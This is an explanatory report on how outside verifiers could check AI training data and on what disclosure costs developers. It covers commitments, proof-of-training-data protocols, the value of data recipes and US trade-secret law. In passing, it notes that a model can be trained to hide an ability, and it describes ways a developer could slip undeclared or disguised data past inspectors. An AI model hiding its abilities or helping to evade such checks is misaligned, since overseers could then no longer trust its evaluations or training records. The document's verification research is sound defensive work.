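# What it costs AI developers to open their training data to outside verifiers

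## What would an outside verifier of training data see?

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as web pages, books, computer code, recorded conversations, worked examples and, increasingly, text written by other models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, starts as billions of random numbers called weights. Training software feeds it the data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. Much of what the model can later do depends on this data, so some proposals for governing AI would set limits on the data itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the example of a rule about whether a model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws.

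The verifier who checks a limit of this kind may be a national regulator, an international inspectorate, inspectors from a rival state or a court-appointed expert. The verifier works from a custody record, which is a log of what data came in, where it came from, what the developer did to it and which training run used it. A custody regime is the set of rules that require a developer to keep this record and let outsiders check it. The cost of the check to the developer depends on what the record contains and how much of it the verifier opens.

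### One document on its way into a model

The data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw material into a model. Commercial developers publish little about theirs. But the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, releases its models with all their data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pipeline for models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

Suppose a security researcher writes a blog post on how to turn a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system into a working attack. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, downloads the post, and the custody record lists its web address, the date and any terms of use. Other sources leave different traces: a contract and a price for a licensed archive, an account and a consent setting for a user's chat, a contractor and written instructions for an expert's worked answer, and the generating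 model and its prompt for synthetic text. OLMo 2, the Institute's earlier model, was trained on text from several of these sources. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, public code, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles in the first stage of training, and later collections such as WildChat, which holds real users' conversations with a chatbot.

Anyone who reads these entries learns who the developer's suppliers are. A verifier wants the entries so that it can test claims about where the data came from. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer trace a random sample of its data by pointing to the text's place in a public dataset, having the supplier confirm the delivery, or producing the program that generated the text.

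The next step is filtering. For OLMo 2's web text, the Institute used a small classifier to give each page a quality score, and kept pages that scored at least 0.01811. Code had to come from a GitHub project with two or more stars, and a question on the Stack Exchange forums needed three votes and its answer five. If the blog post scored 0.0180, it would be dropped at this step. The record of this step contains the filter program, the threshold and whether each document was kept. This is the most useful part of the log for verifying a data ban, since a filter for attack code would be applied here. It also contains a good part of the developer's know-how in curation, which is the choice, filtering, cleaning and rewriting of data before training.

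People copy popular posts, so another program searches the whole collection for duplicates and discards the extras. The list of matches is worth little to a competitor, but a verifier can use it to check whether a filter that caught the original missed a copy on another site.

Then the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues drew a training set of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion. Text they rated highly can appear in the training set more than once, so the blog post may enter training several times, once or never. The data mixture is the share that each source receives. It can fit on a single page, so a visitor who sees it can memorize it.

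The order of the training data also matters. Olmo 3 was first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general material. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of denser text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter round of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model, trained it to handle long documents. For the larger model, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. A full record shows when each batch was used and in which run, so a reader could reconstruct the developer's schedule, including abandoned experiments.

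By this point the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In fine-tuning it learns from sample answers to questions, and then from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks, and a grading program rewards the successful attempts. The blog post's content can reappear in either stage. A contractor may rewrite it as a question and answer, or an engineer may build a task around the same flaw, with the vulnerable software and a check on whether the attack worked. Either version may contain none of the post's original sentences. The model's own attempts are also training data, and they do not exist until the run is under way. Tasks and graders show which skills a developer is spending money on, which arguably makes them as sensitive as the mixture.

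### Why testing the finished model falls short

A verifier could skip the log and test the model instead, which would be simpler. Researchers have worked for years on this problem, called membership inference, in which they try to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Their methods usually rely on a model predicting text from its training data slightly better than other text. Shi and colleagues tried 18 such methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods averaged 0.68. On pretraining data, which makes up most of a model's training data, the best of the simple methods scored only 0.59, and scores shifted by up to 0.42 when the seen and unseen texts differed in ways unrelated to training. Detection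 improved with model size up to 13 billion weights, but the improvement levelled off at 32 billion.

Even a perfect test of this sort would not prove that the training data contains no banned material. The verifier can only test for texts it already has, but a ban on attack code covers every exploit anyone has written, as well as rewritten versions that nobody outside the company has seen.

The other approach is to measure what the model can do, but a recent release shows that this settles little about the training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, and announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had traced the model's hacking skill to security content in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It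 cut both and kept the general coding work. It then tested two versions of the model on the same tasks. In each task, the model gets a program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to break in. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Moonshot released only the version that scored 81%, so an outsider who doubts the announcement would naturally compare it with the older Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On that comparison, hacking skill more than doubled in a model whose maker says it removed the hacking data. The increase probably has an innocent explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and a better programmer makes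 a better hacker. But a filter that caught only a tenth of the hacking data could also have left a model at 81%, and the outsider can't tell from the score which happened. A low score wouldn't settle the question either, since a developer can train a model to hide an ability.

### Fixing the data in place

The verifier needs the log, and needs to know that nobody rewrote it before the inspection. A commitment addresses the second need with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. For example, the standard hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. There is no practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash in January and keep the file locked away. If an inspector opens the file in June and its hash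 matches the published one, the file is the same as it was in January.

For a large collection, the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole collection. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one document later without revealing the others. With a billion documents, about thirty hashes are enough to prove that the blog post was among them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses this structure for something close to a custody record. Before fine-tuning starts, a manifest ties the data sources, the preprocessing code and the rules for which data may be included to one Merkle commitment.

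A hash conceals a file only from people who can't guess its contents. If a developer publishes a list of hashes, anyone with a copy of a blog post can hash it and check whether the result is on the list. To conceal which public pages it used, the developer has to add a secret random string to each file before hashing it. A larger problem is that the hashes commit the developer to a dataset but don't show that any model was trained on it. The developer could publish hashes of a clean dataset and train on a different one.

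### Matching the data to the model

Protocols for *proof of training data* try to close that gap. The idea comes from two 2023 papers. Shavit proposed a scheme for whole data centres in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of every large training run, and inspectors would check that each snapshot belongs to a declared run. This would also catch a second model trained in secret, which checking the declared model cannot do. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked out how to test a single transcript, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and the copies of the weights (checkpoints) that developers save during training.

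Their protocol starts before training. The developer hashes every document and derives a number, the seed, from all the hashes together:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

where H is the hash function, the d's are the documents and r is a short number of the developer's choice. The seed fixes both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Change one character in one document and the order becomes entirely different, so a cheat cannot work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced it.

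After training, the verifier uses a quirk of learning. A model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On an honest transcript, memorisation of each stretch of data peaks at the checkpoint right after that stretch. A false transcript lacks the pattern. In experiments on GPT-2, a small model of 124 million weights, a sample of 1% of the data was enough to see it, and the new checks cost about 1.3% of the original training computation. Where something looks odd, the verifier retrains that stretch and compares the weights.

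The important way to cheat on a ban on certain data is to declare a clean dataset, then train on it along with undeclared data. The memory test cannot detect this because the verifier does not know what to test for. Retraining can detect it if the verifier picks the right stretch of training, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, where nobody can hash the data in advance. Reinforcement learning was one of the two places where Moonshot found its hacking material. The protocol also assumes that the verifier receives the data, weights and code and keeps them secret.

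The technique has since improved. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step in a signed chain, with a hash of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights, and replays a random 1% of the steps during training. In tests, it almost always caught data being added, removed or swapped when the amounts were large enough to poison a model. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can check whether a given text was used in training. The largest model tested had 2 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The fast version of the system also relies on a scrambled program that the developer must be unable to forge, and a national intelligence service would try to forge it.

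Cryptographers are working on a stricter alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else. In ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers any question an auditor asks about the committed data. These proofs are still far too slow for a large training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning, because the forms that take less compute change only a small add-on to the model.

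All these methods establish which files went into a model, but a person or a program still has to inspect the files to find out whether they contain attack code. A search for the blog post's exact text will miss a paraphrase. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could also disguise the data, for example by encoding biological sequences so that an inspector fails to recognise them.

### Five levels of access, five kinds of viewer

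How closely an outsider looks can vary a great deal. The table sets out five levels, from the least exposure to the most.

| Access level | What the viewer gets | What the viewer learns about the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | A description of the kinds of source and their rough size | At most, that the developer crawled security sites |
| Sealed record | Commitments only, no content | Nothing yet, but the developer can no longer add or drop the post unnoticed |
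| Automated check | A limited answer, such as pass or fail, from an agreed program that runs on the data where it lies | Whether the post, or anything the program classes as attack code, went in |
| Supervised reading | Samples to read on the developer's premises or machines, under rules on what readers may take away | Its full text, if the sample includes it, and the texts around it |
| Full copy | The data itself | Everything, for as long as the copy exists |

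Baker and colleagues note that a sealed record stays available for better analysis later. Even if nobody opens it, the record may therefore deter a developer who expects to beat today's checks but not those available in five years.

The same page of a log can be harmless or ruinous to disclose, depending on who sees it. The public includes every competitor and can't be bound to secrecy. A regulator has legal powers over the firm and usually a legal duty to keep what it learns confidential. An opponent in court sees the data under a judge's order and is looking for grounds to win damages. An inspector from an allied state answers to a government that is mostly friendly but has its own interests. An inspector from a rival state may report to the people the developer's security staff are trying to keep out.

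Opening training data to a rival state is especially hard, and weak verification technology makes it harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written with the United States and China in mind, judged that most technical methods needed years of research and proposed physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, as a substitute in the meantime. For training data, this means that where automated checks fail, the verifier will ask for supervised reading or a full copy, which a state is least willing to grant a rival.

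A developer that opens its pipeline risks losing trade secrets, which are information that has value because others do not know it and that the firm takes reasonable steps to protect. It may also give copyright holders the evidence they need to sue. Some of the data concerns private people or cannot legally leave the country, so showing it to an inspector can break the law. A foreign intelligence service can also exploit the access used to prove compliance, which harms the developer's government as well as the firm.

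## How much would a developer lose if rivals learned its data recipe?

A data recipe contains four kinds of secret: the list of sources, the data mixture, the methods of filtering and rewriting, and the data itself. The data includes questions and answers that experts write for the developer, and reinforcement learning environments (tasks and their graders). Some of these secrets would help a rival much more than others, and some are much easier to hide from an inspector.

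### What an inspection gives away

The list of sources is the hardest part of the recipe to hide, because even a public summary gives the main types of source and the custody record lists the suppliers.

Even an automated check can reveal the mixture if the verifier may choose its own questions. It can ask whether code makes up more than half of the training data, then, if not, whether it makes up more than a quarter, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers are enough to find the share of code to within one percentage point. Supervised reading can also reveal the mixture. If inspectors read 400 documents, drawn at random in proportion to their use in training, and 120 of them are code, the true share of code is very probably between 25% and 35%. The parties can limit the leak by agreeing on the questions in advance, or by drawing samples only from the categories a ban covers.

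Filtering and rewriting methods are programs and written instructions, so a rival can learn them in full only if an inspector reads those files during supervised reading. Reading the data alone reveals part of the methods. An inspector who sees a web page next to its rewritten version can guess roughly what the developer told the rewriting model to do.

Only a full copy exposes the bulk of the data, since nobody can memorise trillions of tokens. Expert tasks and environments are more vulnerable, because there are far fewer of them and even a handful is revealing. A properly made sealed record exposes none of the four secrets.

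### How much better data helps

Before 2023, developers mostly chose their mixtures by intuition or by training many models and comparing them. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, showed that a small model could choose the mixture for a large one. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources that include web pages, patents and medical papers. They first trained a reference model of 280 million weights on the collection's default mixture. Then they trained a second model of the same size and kept shifting its mixture towards the sources with the highest excess loss:

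excess loss = loss of the second model − loss of the reference model

A high value means that the source contains something a small model can learn and the second model has not learned yet. The average mixture over the second model's training run became the recipe for a model with 8 billion weights. Compared with the default, it raised the share of one large set of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific preprints from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model needed 75,000 training steps to match what the default mixture achieved in 200,000, a reported speedup of 2.6 times. It finished 6.5 percentage points above the default-mixture model on an average of five tests. The search for the recipe used 8% as much compute as the large model's training.

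On another collection, whose mixture earlier researchers had already tuned, the method only matched their result. The gains from tuning a mixture depend heavily on how poor it was to start with.

Later work on data-mixing laws turned the search into curve fitting. Researchers train a few dozen small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and pick the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. In the version by Ye and colleagues, the formula is

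loss = c + k · exp(t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₙpₙ)

where the p's are the shares of the n sources and the other letters are numbers fitted to the small runs. If t₁ is negative, more of source 1 lowers the loss. The early methods were unreliable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that they estimated the fitted numbers inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3's data mixture in *Olmix*. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, while the collection went through five rounds of additions, removals and revisions and ended with 64 categories. Their best mixture was 3.05 times as data-efficient as the natural one, in which each category's share matches its size, meaning it reached the same performance in about a third of the steps.

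Filtering can matter as much as mixing. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest in which everyone uses the same training code and model sizes and competes only on the data they select from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The organisers ran 416 experiments themselves. With models of 7 billion weights, changing the details of the quality filter raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from 35% to 44%. The best filter was a simple classifier that looks at pairs of words, and its success depended mostly on which examples of good and bad text were chosen to train it.

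Li and colleagues then used their best dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the data's contribution, because the two models also differ in design and in how long their makers kept training after progress had slowed. Li and colleagues' model scored 6.6 points higher than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, and used 40% less compute.

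The largest recent figure comes from *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI. It describes using small language models to rewrite good web pages as questions and answers, lessons and other formats. A model with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens of this data to match what it achieved with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated public web collection, which is a factor of 7.7. The factor was 2.7 against Nemotron-Synth, a strong public dataset that Nvidia had already rewritten. DatologyAI sells this service, and its factors count only training tokens, not the computing needed for the rewriting.

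*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, covers a longer period. It compares small models trained with combinations of seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, scored on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Some practitioners hold the same view. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), better data far outweighs most other improvements of recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from data, but notes that changing the assumptions could move some estimates of that progress by almost a factor of ten.

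### From compute to money

Suppose a training run costs C, and better data gives the same performance for 1/m of the compute. A rival who copies the recipe pays C/m, so it saves up to

C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

The table applies this to a run that would cost $100 million without the better data, a round number chosen for the example.

| Source of the gain | Compared with | m | Largest saving on a $100 million run |
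|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (Xie and colleagues) | The Pile's default mixture | 2.6 | $62 million |
| Mixture (Chen and colleagues, *Olmix*) | Natural proportions | 3.05 | $67 million |
| Filtering (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 6.6 | $85 million |
| Rewriting (*BeyondWeb*) | Lightly curated web text | 7.7 | $87 million |
| Rewriting (*BeyondWeb*) | Best public rewritten data | 2.7 | $63 million |

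A data recipe is worth a lot of money only to a rival planning a very large run. For small models, the savings are modest. Li and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-weight model on 276 billion tokens takes 7,300 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, their final model took about 69,000 hours, and a run needing 6.6 times as much computing would take about 454,000. The recipe would therefore save about 385,000 hours, or roughly $770,000 if an hour costs $2.

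Even then, the formula gives an upper limit that few rivals would reach. A competent rival doesn't start from raw web text, because good public datasets are free, so the 2.7 in the last row is a better guide than the 7.7 above it.

A rival can also search for a good recipe itself, so stealing one saves it only the cost and time of the search. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the search took 8% of the large run's compute. On a $100 million run, a rival would spend $8 million to find a mixture that saves $62 million. Stealing the mixture would save it that $8 million.

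Estimates of what it costs to find a good mixture vary widely. *FastMix* (2026) reports finding one in 1.3 hours on a single graphics chip, then confirms it on a model with 1 billion weights. But its search can use a model of only 1 million weights, and *Olmix* found that models this small rank mixtures poorly. At the high end, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers can often find a high-quality mixture for less than the cost of one full training run, though even a tenth of that is a lot of money for a frontier developer.

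A stolen mixture may also work poorly with a rival's data. The right share of medical papers, for example, depends on how many the developer has, how good they are and what else is in the collection. Chen and colleagues had to recompute their mixture whenever the collection changed, although reusing old ratios cut that work by about three quarters. Xie and colleagues used a small model to search for a good mixture, and when they repeated the search with a larger one, it favoured a different set of web pages. A rival may therefore find another mixture that works about as well.

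It is also unclear how far these gains carry over to the largest models. The experiments above used models of at most 8 billion weights, less than 1% of the size of Kimi K3. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. It compares models of 15 million to 7 billion weights trained on random samples of web text, with and without standard filtering, repeating the data as often as it helped. Small models did better on the filtered text. But with the smallest sample, models of 330 million weights or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text, because they could ignore the junk and learn from the extra material.

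Mohri and colleagues predict from these runs that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ in its first stage of training, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, which is a million times less. Commercial runs are bigger, but filtering probably still helps most of them. The prediction also covers only standard filters for web text, not the value of rewriting or expert-written tasks to a very large model.

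### How recipes get out without an inspector

A developer that releases its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has already revealed part of its data mixture. Tokenizers are usually built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common in that sample. An outsider can count pairs in texts of each language and work out which blend would produce the same order. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this method to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude were trained on about 60% code. These are shares of the tokenizer's sample, which may differ from the model's training data, and the categories are coarse. Outsiders can learn less about particular documents from the finished model,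 because tests of whether a document was in the training data do only moderately better than chance.

Rivals could also learn a developer's data recipe through its suppliers. Developers buy labelled data and expert tasks from outside firms, and one firm may serve several competitors. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, whose customers included Google, Meta and xAI, kept project files marked confidential in online documents that anyone with the link could open. A leak at a supplier is serious because it can expose the tasks themselves. This also makes the supplier entries in a custody record sensitive, since a rival could use them to find firms to hire and a hostile state could use them to find firms to hack.

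Employees who change jobs take their knowledge of a developer's methods with them, and courts have given developers limited help. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought there. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge in California dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

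A rival can also train on the finished model's answers, without seeing its data or knowing the recipe. *BeyondWeb* traces this approach to small models that learned from stories written by GPT-4, and to Microsoft's Phi models, which trained partly on synthetic text and beat models up to ten times their size. The rival's model picks up some of what the original learned, along with its errors and blind spots. Running a large model to write billions of tokens is also expensive. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of existing web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a language model wrote from scratch, so a rival may not need a stronger model's knowledge to get much of the benefit of synthetic text.

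A secret recipe loses value as free ones get closer to matching it, and researchers keep publishing good ones. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) comes with 22 trillion tokens of data and tested mixture ratios. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rewriting web text, includes the instructions given to the rewriting model, and describes a resulting dataset of 486 billion tokens.

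### A secret that stopped being useful

A recipe can also lose its value while it stays secret. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes the ruling in *CreateAI Holdings v. Bot Auto*, which a Texas appeals court decided on September 15, 2026. CreateAI, a former developer of self-driving trucks, accused Bot Auto, a company founded by CreateAI's ex-chief executive, of taking its trade secrets. These included its system for labelling road images. CreateAI's trucks had relied on several convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition model, and people had to mark the objects and hazards in huge numbers of pictures to train them.

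Bot Auto used a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it mostly on unlabelled data. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but the court did not accept this as proof that Bot Auto had taken the much more detailed labelling system. The evidence suggested that the system would have been little use to Bot Auto anyway.

Brown cautions against reading a general rule into the case. The court was reviewing the denial of a temporary injunction on preliminary evidence, and it also relied on doubts about secrecy and the lack of irreparable harm. Still, a language-model developer faces the same risk. A carefully tuned web filter matters less if the next improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and a reinforcement-learning environment that is difficult for today's models provides no training signal once models solve it every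 time.

### Three months as a rough guide

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long a lead lasts in practice. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell only as a service. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on an index of many tests and found the date on which a closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

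If Moonshot can match a closed model in three months without knowing that model's data recipe, keeping the recipe secret cannot have protected the lead for much longer than that. By that reasoning, a developer would lose less if the verifier could read its data mixture only some months after the model's release.

But the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day for every day without a better open release. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which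 used 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the fairer measure, because developers can prepare for public questions.

A gap in test scores reflects differences in chips, engineers and money as well as data. Even after a follower catches up by using more compute, the leader's data methods may stay secret and keep saving the leader money on every new model.

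### Is a description of the data a secret at all?

Many developers treat their data recipes as confidential. The legal scholar Matulionyte (2026) notes in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that the French developer Mistral AI calls both its training data and its training methods trade secrets, and that OpenAI described the data sources for its early models but refused to for GPT-4. xAI has challenged in court a California law that requires a public summary of training data. Han, another legal scholar whom Matulionyte quotes, calls training data a developer's "secret recipe" and argues that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to build new systems.

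The behaviour of companies that give their models away lends this some support. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company that publishes its weights gives away the result of the whole training run, so the data must matter to it for some other reason. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a few developers that also publish data and code, including the Allen Institute and Hugging Face. It places Nvidia in between because Nvidia releases much of its data but not all.

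Developers may also keep their training data secret to avoid lawsuits. Matulionyte suggests that lawsuits against AI developers may explain the general decline in openness, and gives the example of Stability AI, which named the public dataset behind its first image generators but disclosed less with each new version. Hiding the name of a public dataset gives a developer no advantage over competitors, who can download the same dataset. Avoiding a lawsuit is valuable, but Matulionyte doubts that trade-secret law protects this kind of value.

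The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure laws, makes a similar case in its *FAQ*. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can but keeps the proportions and the process secret. The group similarly wants AI developers to list their datasets, but would let them keep the mixing and proportions secret. This compromise removes much of the conflict, because the measured gains come mainly from mixing, filtering and rewriting, which an ingredients list leaves out. The comparison works less well for licensed archives and commissioned tasks, where a supplier's name can reveal to competitors what the developer is working on.

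Neither side disputes that expert tasks, environments and users' conversations are worth protecting, and these are the hardest things for a rival to reproduce. A rival can rediscover a data mixture by training small models, but it would need a large user base to collect a million conversations. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could dominate one technical area by training directly on feedback from their users. The compute formula is the wrong measure for this kind of data, because a rival who obtained a full copy would save the cost of hiring the experts, building the environments or attracting the users. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* proposes, as future work, comparing what developers spend on data suppliers and environment builders with what they spend on chips and researchers.

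## Can a government lawfully force disclosure of training-data secrets?

Trade secrets are property in the United States, so a developer can argue that a government demand for its data records takes its property. The strength of that argument depends mainly on who will see the information and what the developer had reason to expect. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now making that argument in court against California.

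### What the law protects

US federal law and California law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Anyone may work out a trade secret by lawful means, such as studying a product on sale. Researchers have estimated the mix of languages in a model's training data from its tokenizer, and this probably gave the developer no grounds for a trade-secret claim.

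A selection of public material can qualify as a trade secret even if anyone can get each item in it. The level of detail matters more than whether the items are public. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that a company can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general descriptions, which give a competitor little to copy. For example, a developer can say that it filters web pages and still keep its classifier and threshold secret. By this test, filter programs, exact mixtures and expert tasks should qualify fairly easily, but it is less clear whether the names of the sources would.

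A trade secret stays legally protected when its owner shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it, and firms routinely share secrets with contractors and lawyers on this basis. A developer that shows its records to a regulator in confidence still owns the secret and can sue a rival who steals it. Federal officials who leak it commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request government records. Publication permanently ends the secret, so a public summary, the lowest of the five access levels, can cause more legal trouble than supervised reading, which shows far more to a few people.

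### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Before Monsanto could sell a pesticide, it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data on health, safety and environmental effects. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and the Court's ruling on the data depended on when the company had submitted it.

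| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency would not publish data marked as trade secrets, or use it for a competitor without consent | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could use and disclose data on the new terms | No |

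Monsanto lost on the newest data because it had submitted the data knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell. It had a possible claim on the data from 1972 to 1978, because the government had promised secrecy and then went back on the promise. Even for that data, the company could not get a court order to stop the disclosure. It could only sue the federal government for money afterwards.

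The Court has since read *Monsanto* narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop, and it described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. That suggests a government would have a stronger legal case for requiring records on pathogen or cyberattack data than for requiring openness in general. No court has yet applied this distinction to AI.

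### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts those used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, which the table groups by subject.

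| Subject | What the developer must describe | What a detailed answer could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; when it collected the data | Suppliers |
| Legal status | Whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information | Mostly grounds for a lawsuit |
| Content | Number of data points, in ranges if the data keeps changing; types of data; whether the developer used synthetic data | The scale of each collection |
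| Use | How the data serves the system's purpose; any cleaning or processing and the reason for it; when development first used the data | Curation methods and the training schedule |

The topics listed in the statute do not include the data mixture. Even exact dataset sizes would not reveal it, because developers repeat some text and leave out other text. The statute does not specify how much detail developers must give, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

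### xAI's claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published a short summary the next day as a precaution. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. The request, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), rests on property, free speech and vagueness.

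xAI's property claim covers the sources and sizes of its datasets and the methods of cleaning them. The company's lawyers use legal text to show why a source can be valuable. Many developers might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, but a developer that also uses a less obvious site, such as Justia, has material its rivals lack. The lawyers add that xAI's employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time.

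xAI's bolder theory is that forced publication is a taking in itself, whatever the state's reasons, because it destroys the owner's right to keep others out. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won with that theory in a trade-secret case. The company's fallback is the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which a court weighs the economic damage, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI argues that publication would cost it its competitive edge and that only competitors could make use of the information. It also points out that it began developing models in March 2023, ten months before the bill appeared.

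The most useful precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish, and a federal appeals court ruled that this was a taking. xAI's lawyers quote an opinion in that case to argue that a state must show more than a possible benefit before it destroys valuable secrets.

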